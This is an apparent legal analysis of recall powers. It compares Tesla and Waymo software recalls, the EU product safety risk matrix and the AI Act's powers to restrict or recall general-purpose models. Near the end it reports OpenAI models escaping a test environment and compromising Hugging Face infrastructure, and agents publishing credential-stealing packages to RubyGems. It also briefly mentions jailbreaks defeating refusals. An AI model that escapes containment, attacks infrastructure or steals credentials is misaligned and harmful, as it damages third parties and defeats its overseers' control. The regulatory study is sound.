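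The fault in Autosteer resembles a weakness in an AI model's refusals or classifiers, which are also controls against misuse and which jailbreaks can foreseeably get around. But a driver whose attention drifts is the careless owner whom the vehicle statute protects, while someone who writes a jailbreak usually intends to defeat the control. Under Leventhal's distinction, the driver's inattention looks like ordinary abuse, but jailbreaking might count as gross abuse, depending on how common it is.

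### Waymo: a fault that came with an update

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has recalled its software repeatedly since 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed in May 2025, covers the recall of 1,212 units with software older than its November 2024 release. The December 2025 recall, the fourth in two years according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, concerned school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Some Waymo cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on while children might still be crossing.

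Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time this did no harm. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car. Neither feature was unreasonable by itself. Testing the older software could not have revealed the behaviour, because it appeared only with the new release.

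NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency opened its investigation after a media report of one incident. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected units between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board did not decide on a recall until 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided to file. A robotaxi may be safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that its maker should fix.

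Waymo's later recalls follow the same pattern, with a small number of incidents and a repair to the whole fleet:

- *Flooded roads.* On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied car met a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, as the company recounted in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It slowed but failed to stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and maps the same day and recalled 3,791 vehicles.
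- *Freeway construction zones.* Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) carries a submission date of 2 July. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reported that the company was keeping its cars off freeways until it had a fix.
- *Closed freeway lanes.* On 19 November the company filed another freeway recall, over eleven incidents without a collision, by the count in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).
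- *Police directing traffic.* A second filing that day followed a single crash in May. A car had stopped at an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer and driven on. Waymo had finished the update on 6 November.

The freeway recalls show what happens when no update is ready. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the California Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The company then stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on the remedy, but its cars still carried passengers on other roads. The department controls where driverless cars may operate in California, and its ban did not depend on NHTSA's recall process. When a fault is confined to one setting, closing that setting protects the public just as much as grounding the fleet, with much less disruption.

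### Whether the updates worked

An update reaches cars far more reliably than a letter asking owners to visit a garage. By January 2026 the Autosteer update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That doesn't show that the update made the cars safe. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 crashes in updated cars and some worrying preliminary tests. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, which made it a weak safeguard against inattentive driving.

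The school-bus update also came into question quickly. The Austin school district told CBS News that it had recorded another violation after Waymo said the problem was fixed (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into the recall because most of the incidents reported in its investigation had happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency has not yet said whether the repair failed or some other fault produces the same behaviour. Unlike replacing a broken wheel with a stronger one, training a behaviour out of one situation may leave it in another.

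Other investigations have not led to a recall so far. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining reports that Teslas on Full Self-Driving ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covered 2.9 million cars and, by December, 62 complaints (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla had until late February 2026 to answer the agency's questions. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes, based on partly redacted federal records (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The fact that a system was on does not prove that it caused a crash, as shown by the many cases NHTSA set aside in its Autopilot review. Waymo is still under investigation over a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked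 SUV and, by Waymo's account in NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), suffered minor injuries.

NHTSA may also close a case once a maker has improved its software. In April 2026, after six software updates, it closed its investigation of Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that drives a parked car to its owner. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed (*Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA*, 2026).

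### Is an update a recall?

In most of these cases, no car went back to a workshop, although the word "recall" suggests that. Tesla sent car owners a software update. Waymo had repaired every car with the school-bus fault before it filed the form, and it had no customers to notify because it owned all the cars. The objection is that calling these updates recalls frightens the public and penalizes companies for routine software improvements.

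Under the statute, a safety-related defect triggers the duty to recall and to provide a free remedy, whether a mechanic makes the repair or it arrives as a wireless software update. Cruise took the same view. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, it called its recall filing the standard protocol for telling consumers about hardware or software safety issues that need a remedy.

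A recall's formal status also has practical effects. Tesla must report how many cars have received the Autosteer update, and NHTSA can ask whether the update works. When NHTSA found that Tesla had made other, apparently related changes outside the recall, it asked why the company had not included them. If a safety repair were treated as an ordinary software update, the public might never learn about the defect, and the agency would have less to check the repair against.

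The word "recall" doesn't specify whether a product must be taken out of use. It covers both Tesla's two million cars, which stayed on the road, and Cruise's driverless fleet, which was to stay off the road until the company had installed new software. This ambiguity is tolerable in vehicle law because the manufacturer chooses the remedy. An order to "recall" a hosted AI model would have to specify whether the developer must change the model or switch it off.

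## EU product safety law: the test of serious risk

Under EU product safety law, a national authority that finds a "serious risk" normally has to get the product off the market, and the company can contest the decision afterwards. In the United States, by contrast, a carmaker can refuse to comply with a recall order and make the government prove its case in court. The EU authority can find a serious risk without a record of failures. It estimates how likely the product is to hurt someone and how badly, then reads the level of risk from a table.

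### Two regulations and two thresholds

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* covers products that have their own EU-wide rules, such as toys and machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* covers other consumer products, as well as risks that the product-specific rules leave out. National market surveillance authorities enforce both.

Both regulations define risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm, combined with the severity of that harm. A hazard is anything in a product that can hurt someone, such as a sharp edge or a live wire.

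The market surveillance regulation sets two thresholds. A "product presenting a risk" could harm health, safety or another interest protected by the rules for that kind of product, such as the environment or public security. The potential harm must go beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended purpose or in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. For a "product presenting a serious risk", the combination of probability and severity must also require "rapid intervention" by the authorities. They must base this judgement on a risk assessment that takes account of normal and foreseeable use.

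A serious risk is one that requires rapid intervention, and the definition expressly includes risks whose effects are not immediate. An authority can therefore act at once against a chemical that causes cancer many years later.

The consumer regulation has the same two levels under different names. A "safe" product presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and compatible with its use. Any other product is "dangerous", and some dangerous products also present a serious risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned probability and severity in its definition of serious risk, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)346* shows, but the current definition does not. The omission probably changes little, because the word "risk" already includes both.

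Neither definition is much help by itself, because it is circular to say that an authority must intervene rapidly when a risk calls for rapid intervention. In practice, whether an authority must do so depends on the Commission's method for measuring risk.

The consumer regulation also lists what authorities should consider when they judge whether a product is safe, including the effect of other products connected to it, cybersecurity protection against malicious third parties and, where relevant, the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The legislators evidently had software in mind, although the EU's specific powers over general-purpose AI models are in a separate law, the AI Act.

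### Article 19, step by step

Article 19 of the European Union's market surveillance regulation governs products that present a serious risk. The consumer regulation applies the same article to consumer products. Together with the procedural rules around it, it works as follows:

1. The authority assesses the risk, taking account of the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur.
2. It gives the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.
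3. It considers whether anything short of withdrawal or recall would eliminate the serious risk.
4. If nothing else would be effective, it ensures that the product is withdrawn or recalled. Alternatively, it ensures a ban on further supply. As worded, the condition about other effective means applies to withdrawal and recall but not to a ban.
5. It immediately notifies the Commission.

The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it under national law. A country can let its authority issue orders directly or require it to apply to a court first. The authority must also act proportionately. If a company could reliably eliminate a serious risk with a software update, the authority would have no basis in Article 19 for recalling the product, though it might still stop new sales until the update was ready.

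Under Article 19, as under the consumer regulation, comparison with a safer product or design is not a ground for finding a serious risk. For example, a new hammer with a stronger head does not make other hammers a serious risk. Without this rule, every improvement could make older products candidates for recall.

The rule limits what an authority can argue, but it also means the authority doesn't have to find a better product. In the X-car case, the US government lost largely because GM's cars had performed as well as their rivals. Under Article 19, a danger that a whole industry shares can still be serious. But when no official standard settles whether a consumer product is safe, authorities also consider the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect, both of which depend partly on what other companies sell.

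Under the EU's consumer regulation, an authority that acts against a product posing a serious risk has four working days to report the measure through Safety Gate, the alert system for dangerous products. The Commission then has four working days to check the report and pass it on to other EU countries. Once an authority in one country has found a consumer product dangerous, authorities elsewhere in the EU presume that it is dangerous.

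The Commission itself may also prohibit, suspend or restrict a product that presents a serious risk, or attach conditions to its sale, throughout the EU. It can do this only if other EU procedures cannot deal with the risk adequately and only an EU-wide measure would be effective. Every measure must have an end date.

### How authorities measure risk

The European Commission set out its method in *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019), in an annex to Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417. The European Commission (2023) amended the decision to settle who is responsible for personal data in the alert system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) has made the same basic method binding on authorities since 13 December 2024. The older guidelines are still useful because they contain worked examples.

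The 2024 method determines how authorities classify risks in the alert system, while Article 19 requires only an "appropriate" risk assessment. But an authority would find it awkward to report one level of risk and act on another.

The assessor begins with a *harm scenario*, the chain of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. It has at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this causes an accident, and the accident causes harm. The assessor can divide these into at most five steps and must choose the shortest path. The limit matters because each added condition can make the scenario look less likely, and an assessor who added enough of them could make almost any accident seem improbable.

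The assessor then chooses one of four levels of severity:

- *Level 1:* first aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely.
- *Level 2:* the person may need to visit a hospital but recovers more or less completely within six months.
- *Level 3:* the person normally has to stay in hospital, and the effects last more than six months or include a permanent loss of function.
- *Level 4:* the harm is or could be fatal, affects reproduction or offspring, or causes more than about 10 per cent disability.

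Next, the assessor gives each step a probability and multiplies them. The result is the probability that the scenario will occur during the product's foreseeable lifetime. The matrix combines it with the severity level:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
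| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If there are several scenarios, the one with the highest risk determines the product's risk level. The assessor usually starts with an ordinary user and then considers others, such as children.

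Under the European Commission's guidelines, assessors account for misuse by estimating its probability, whereas Judge Leventhal had to draw a line between ordinary and gross abuse. Assessors can consider even scenarios that nobody would reasonably foresee, because their very low probability will keep them from dominating the result. This avoids arguments about where to draw the line, but it works only if bizarre misuse is in fact rare.

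### A socket protector and a hammer

One of the examples in the guidelines is a plastic socket protector, which parents put in an electrical outlet to stop small children from pushing metal objects into it. In this model the holes for the plug are too narrow. The plug can get stuck, so a parent who pulls it out may remove the protector too without noticing. The guidelines also calculate the risk from an unprotected socket:

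| Step | With the faulty protector | Unprotected socket |
|---|---|---|
| The protector comes out with the plug | 9/10 | – |
| Nobody notices | 1/10 | – |
| A child is playing with a thin metal object | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| The child is unattended | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| The child pushes the object into the socket | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| The object reaches a live part | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The shock kills the child | 1/4 | 1/4 |
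| *Overall probability* | 27/160,000, or about 1 in 5,900 | 3/80,000, or about 1 in 26,700 |
| *Risk at severity level 4* | Serious | High |

The faulty protector makes a death four and a half times as likely as an unprotected socket does. The difference comes from the fourth step. The guidelines don't explain the two figures, but presumably parents watch a child more closely when they know the socket is open. A safeguard that people wrongly trust can therefore be worse than none. (Under the 2024 rules an assessor would have to merge some of the seven steps, but this would not change the overall probability.)

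The guidelines also include a scenario in which a child is burned but survives. This outcome is three times as likely as a death, but the burn is only a level 1 injury, so the risk is low. The product as a whole still presents a serious risk because the risk in the fatal scenario is serious.

The example of a hammer with a weak head shows how the severity of an injury affects the risk level. Based on tests, the chance of the head breaking during the hammer's life is 1 in 10. The guidelines estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a piece hits the user's upper body, a 1 in 3 chance that it hits the head, and a 1 in 20 chance that it hits an eye. The product is 1 in 6,000, almost the same as for the fatal shock. But losing the sight of one eye is a level 3 injury, so the hammer's risk is high, not serious.

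BAuA's *Safety Gate*, a guide by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, works through the same example. It concludes that the authority would not have to report the hammer to the alert system, but that the hammer is still a dangerous product and requires appropriate measures. If the tests had put the chance of breakage at two in three, the overall probability would have been 1 in 900 and the risk would have been serious.

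Because many of these figures are rough, the guidelines recommend repeating the calculation with different ones. In their example, a candle contains seeds that can catch fire and fill a home with toxic fumes. They first estimate the probability of a death at about 1 in 150. If the chance that someone inhales the fumes is 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the probability of a death falls to about 1 in 7,400, but the risk is still serious. A further tenfold reduction would lower the risk level from serious to high.

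The European Commission's 2024 rules let authorities presume a serious risk, without calculating it, for some well-documented dangers, such as small parts in toys for children under three. Authorities can also do this if the company has voluntarily recalled the product. They could therefore presume a serious risk even if a company recalled a consumer product "out of an abundance of caution", as Tesla said of its driving software.

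Another presumption covers products whose probable harm is at level 3 or 4 if users can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves. A buyer can't see that a hammer's head is weak, so an authority could arguably now presume a serious risk in the hammer case too. If authorities read this presumption broadly, the matrix would matter much less for severe harms.

### What the method takes for granted

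The method works well for the socket protector because the assessor knows what goes wrong, who is nearby and what an electric shock does to a child. Nobody needs to have been hurt yet, and the European Commission warns in its guidelines against treating a lack of reported accidents as evidence of low risk. But the assessor must be able to describe how the harm would come about. If experts suspect that a product is dangerous but can't say how it would cause harm, the assessor has no steps whose probabilities can be multiplied.

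The probabilities also need some basis. The hammer test provides a basis for one, and rough geometry gives the chance of hitting an eye. The figures for children and parents look more like educated guesses. The guidelines call an estimate made in a single step a "guesstimate" and warn that critics could use it to attack the whole assessment. Splitting the scenario into steps helps only when there is evidence for at least some of them. BAuA says risk assessment is subjective even with the guidelines.

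The guidelines' worked examples are all accidents. It is harder to estimate how often someone will try to cause harm on purpose. Unlike a child who finds an open socket by chance, an attacker looks for the steps that work and repeats them, so multiplying the steps' separate probabilities could greatly understate the danger.

The severity scale is designed around an individual victim. One death is already level 4, so a shock that kills one child and a fire that kills a hundred people receive the same score. The 2024 rules add a scale for harm to other interests, such as the environment or public security. Its highest level is a large negative effect that is irreversible in several respects. This scale feeds into the same four columns of the risk matrix. Any harm with a probability below one in a million falls at the bottom of the matrix and is a low risk, however many people it might kill.

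The probability, too, refers to one product, not everything a company has sold. If shops sold a million of the weak hammers, the guidelines' figures would imply about 170 people losing the sight of an eye, but the risk level would be the same as for a single hammer. The guidelines consider the number of people exposed later, in deciding what to do. If many people use a product, even a less than serious risk may require quick action. This separation is hard to apply to a hosted AI model, which is arguably one product used by millions of people.

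The guidelines also do not add separate risks together. In their example, an angle grinder has a high risk of electric shock and a high risk of fire, but the two do not automatically amount to a serious risk. The reason given is that an assessor could otherwise keep raising the total for any product by inventing hundreds of scenarios. This precaution is sensible for a grinder, which can hurt people in only a few important ways. For a product with thousands of uses, however, the single worst scenario may be a poor measure of the total harm.

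### Products that comply but are still dangerous

Under Article 16 of the European Union's market surveillance regulation, authorities must act if a product breaks the applicable rules or is liable to endanger users' health or safety. Either ground is enough, as in US vehicle law, so a company can't rely on having followed the rules.

Compliance helps the company because the European Union's consumer regulation presumes that a product is safe if it meets the relevant European standards, though only for the risks those standards cover. An authority can still act if it has evidence that the product is dangerous. According to the guidelines, it then needs a particularly well-documented risk assessment to show the danger, and it should call for a change to the standard to deal with similar products.

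A product can break a rule without posing a serious risk. For example, a product with incomplete markings may harm nobody. If a product fails a safety test, authorities normally assume it poses some risk unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, but they still have to assess how great the risk is.

Serious risk triggers rapid action, but Article 16 also allows a recall without any finding of serious risk. The authority first requires the company to correct the problem within a set period. If the company fails to do so, or the danger persists, the authority must ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled, or that its supply is banned or restricted.

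Corrections include repairing the product, adding warnings, alerting the users at risk and setting conditions for its sale. Authorities can require the last three only if the product is liable to be dangerous in certain circumstances or to certain users. A tool that is safe for trained workers but dangerous for children could therefore stay on sale with conditions. A tool whose head may fly off in anyone's hands would have to be repaired or taken off the market.

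## The EU AI Act: when the Commission may restrict or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Under EU product safety law, an authority normally has to identify a risk of a certain size or a breach of the rules to justify a recall. But the AI Act's recall clause requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission and eventually the EU's judges will have to work out what makes a model recallable.

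Before recalling a model, the Commission would normally start with a suspicion, then request information and evaluate the model. Its AI Office does most of this work.

### Systemic risk

The AI Act (original text in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) sets out two sets of duties for model developers. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models and deals mostly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

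Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. In the wording that Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, such a risk has three elements:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
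- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the products that other companies build on a model.

The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and an autonomous model that people struggle to control. The first risk comes from what the model is able to do, so a model can pose a systemic risk even when it works as its developer intended.

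The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum probability, so a very unlikely catastrophe can qualify even where the product safety matrix would rate it as low risk. That makes the definition better suited to the worst harms people fear from AI. But systemic risk alone can't be enough for a recall. If it were, the Commission could recall every leading model on the market, because the Act treats the most advanced models at any given time as models with systemic risk.

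### From a suspicion to an evaluation

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove the risk. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, though it can also do so without an alert.

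A company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's developer has broken the rules, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer for the documents it has to keep and for anything else needed to assess its compliance with the Act. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

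Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the Office has gathered is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the Board, which represents the member states.

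When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without this rule, a developer could learn from the logs which dangers the Commission was testing for and patch only those.

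The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they have had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be difficult in a small field, since the people who best know how to test these models may well have worked for the companies that make them.

### The missing threshold in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request from a developer "where necessary and appropriate":

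- *Point (a):* measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.
- *Point (b):* measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- *Point (c):* restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

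Point (a) depends on a developer's legal duties and point (b) on the result of an evaluation, but point (c) has no condition of its own. On a literal reading of the Act, the Commission needs more evidence to ask a developer for a better classifier than to ask it to take the whole model off the market.

The text can be read in three ways.

On the narrowest reading, point (c) has the same threshold as point (b), so the Commission can request a recall only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. This removes the oddity, because the harsher measure would need at least as much evidence as the milder one. It also gives developers a reasonably clear standard. "Concern" requires less than proof that the model will cause harm, but "substantiated" rules out speculation.

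The borrowed threshold creates problems elsewhere, though. Article 93 applies to all general-purpose models, including many that pose no systemic risk. If the developer of such a model ignored its duties for years, the Commission could fine it but could not have the model withdrawn. Point (a) also leaves a gap because it covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. If the developer of a highly capable model refused to protect its weights from theft, the Commission couldn't use point (a). Point (b) would require it to evaluate the model first, and an evaluation of the model's capabilities may reveal little about how well the weights are protected.

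Under the second reading, point (c) applies as written. The legislators put a condition in point (b) but not in point (c), so a court should not add one. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* fits this reading. It lists requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model among the powers the Commission may use when informal talks with a developer are "not sufficient". It lists access to a model for evaluations separately and doesn't describe an evaluation as a condition for a recall. But it is a short answer to a general question, and it would be unwise to treat it as a considered legal position.

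On the third reading, point (c) stands alone but is limited by proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A measure is proportionate if it suits its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive in relation to its benefit. The words "necessary and appropriate" express much the same idea. The Commission could therefore not recall a model if a rate limit or a stronger classifier would deal with the danger just as well.

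| Situation | Point (c) borrows the threshold of (b) | Point (c) stands alone | Proportionality limits (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation raises serious concern and the developer refuses to act | Recall possible | Recall possible | Recall possible if no restriction would be enough |
| Outside researchers report a grave danger, but the Commission has not evaluated the model | No recall yet | Recall possible | Probably a restriction while the Commission investigates |
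| A developer without systemic-risk models keeps failing to publish a summary of its training data | No recall | Recall possible in principle | Recall only if orders and fines have failed, if at all |

The third reading is the most convincing, because it fits the wording and avoids the absurd result that a recall is easier to justify than a mitigation measure. Proportionality helps the Commission choose between measures once it knows how large the danger is, but it leaves open how sure the Commission must be that the danger exists and how it should treat a tiny chance of an enormous harm. EU product safety law has a matrix for this purpose and US vehicle law has decades of court decisions, but the AI Act has neither for models.

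Commentators have so far written more about whether the Commission will use the power than about the threshold for using it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises companies to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting. He adds that even a restriction could leave Europeans without certain versions or functions of a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought that having to stop using a system until it is shown to comply could hurt a company more than a fine.

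### Urgent measures

Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission may also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find *prima facie* (on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has infringed the Act.

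Unlike the ordinary recall power in Article 93, the emergency power has an explicit threshold. It also requires an apparent infringement, so if a developer has followed every rule and its model still turns out to be dangerous, the Commission has to rely on Article 93.

A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that an order keeping a model off the market is much more than a procedural arrangement and that only the legislators could have created the power to issue one. The Commission would presumably answer that proceedings are of little use if the damage happens before they end.

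### Hearings, fines and courts

*Article 94*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, shows that model developers have the procedural rights that product safety law gives other companies. These include at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

Developers get better protection against fines than against recalls. Under the implementing regulation, they have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and their outside lawyers and experts can inspect most of the file. It is strange that a company has more time to contest a fine than to contest the loss of its product, but speed matters more in a recall.

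Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict or recall a model, but the Commission cannot carry out either measure itself. If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fine may not be enough to make the largest developers comply. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, €5 billion of it from Europe, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, which is about what it earns there in six weeks. If a recall lasted longer than that, a company that cared only about revenue would do better to pay the fine and leave the model online. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept disobeying, but Article 101 doesn't clearly provide for daily penalties. The term "periodic penalty payment" appears only where the article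 explains how to set the amount.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act. The Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a developer that wants to keep its model online in the meantime has to persuade the judges to suspend the decision, whereas a US carmaker can wait for the government to sue.

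The developer and the Commission can also settle. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Most cases will probably end this way, much as Tesla agreed to recalls while disputing NHTSA's analysis. The Commission can reopen proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

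### Clearer rules for AI systems

The AI Act's rules for finished AI systems are more precise. Article 79 adopts the definition of a "product presenting a risk" from EU product safety law and applies it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system.

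Under Article 82, if a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, but point (b) of Article 93 has a similar effect because it applies when there is concern about a risk, even without an infringement.

The difference arose because legislators originally wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. They added the part about models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and did not adapt all the definitions.

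The drafters left the definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" unchanged, so both still refer only to AI systems. By analogy, recalling a hosted model would mean disabling it for its existing users in the EU, including companies that reach it through an API. The definition of "making available on the market" covers models but refers to the EU market, so a developer could probably comply by blocking users in the EU while keeping the model online elsewhere.

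A developer's own chatbot may fall under both the rules for models and the rules for systems. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that amendments of July 2026 gave the Commission exclusive competence over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and allow it to impose periodic penalty payments in such cases. If a chatbot is dangerous because of how the company built it, the Commission might find it easier to use the rules for systems, where the law is clearer and the penalties are stronger. If the danger lies in the model and other companies have also built on it, acting against one chatbot won't be enough.

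### What counts as a serious incident

The Commission can only act on dangers it knows about. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act's definition of the term was another that the legislators wrote for AI systems. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
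- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four describe harm that has already happened. The Commission's draft guidance for AI systems takes the same approach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* cites the guidance's example of a system that misreads a medical image and so leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A model that escapes from a test environment without doing damage would not meet the definition, although a regulator might worry far more about the escape than about one misread scan.

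The issue became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. LawAI doubts that the text of the definition required OpenAI to do so, because nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

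The Commission has tried to close the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents, giving cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights as examples. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI and most other leading developers have signed, uses similar language. LawAI finds this interpretation persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to inform the Commission about systemic risks, and a definition limited to physical damage would defeat that purpose. But neither document binds a court, and a developer could argue that it shouldn't be fined for failing to report something the Act's definition leaves out.

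It is even less certain whether developers must report near-misses. LawAI argues that they should have to when a near-miss shows a material increase in a model's systemic risk, and wants the Commission to say so in its guidelines. The case is strong for rare and severe hazards, where waiting for harm means waiting until the worst has happened. But a developer would have to judge for itself whether the risk had materially increased, and it has an interest in concluding that it hadn't.

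Two other events suggest that this matters in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office. The company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

The Hugging Face case also showed a limit of the recall power. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The AI Act essentially covers models on the EU market, although some lawyers argue that a model headed for that market must comply during its development. LawAI thinks OpenAI still had to include the internal model in its report because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. But the Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the market, so point (c)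 would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol but probably not to the internal model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began cautiously. It described its informal talks with developers as a "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them after 2 August. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reported that researchers and civil-society groups had urged it to act sooner. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Commission also faced pressure against enforcement. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

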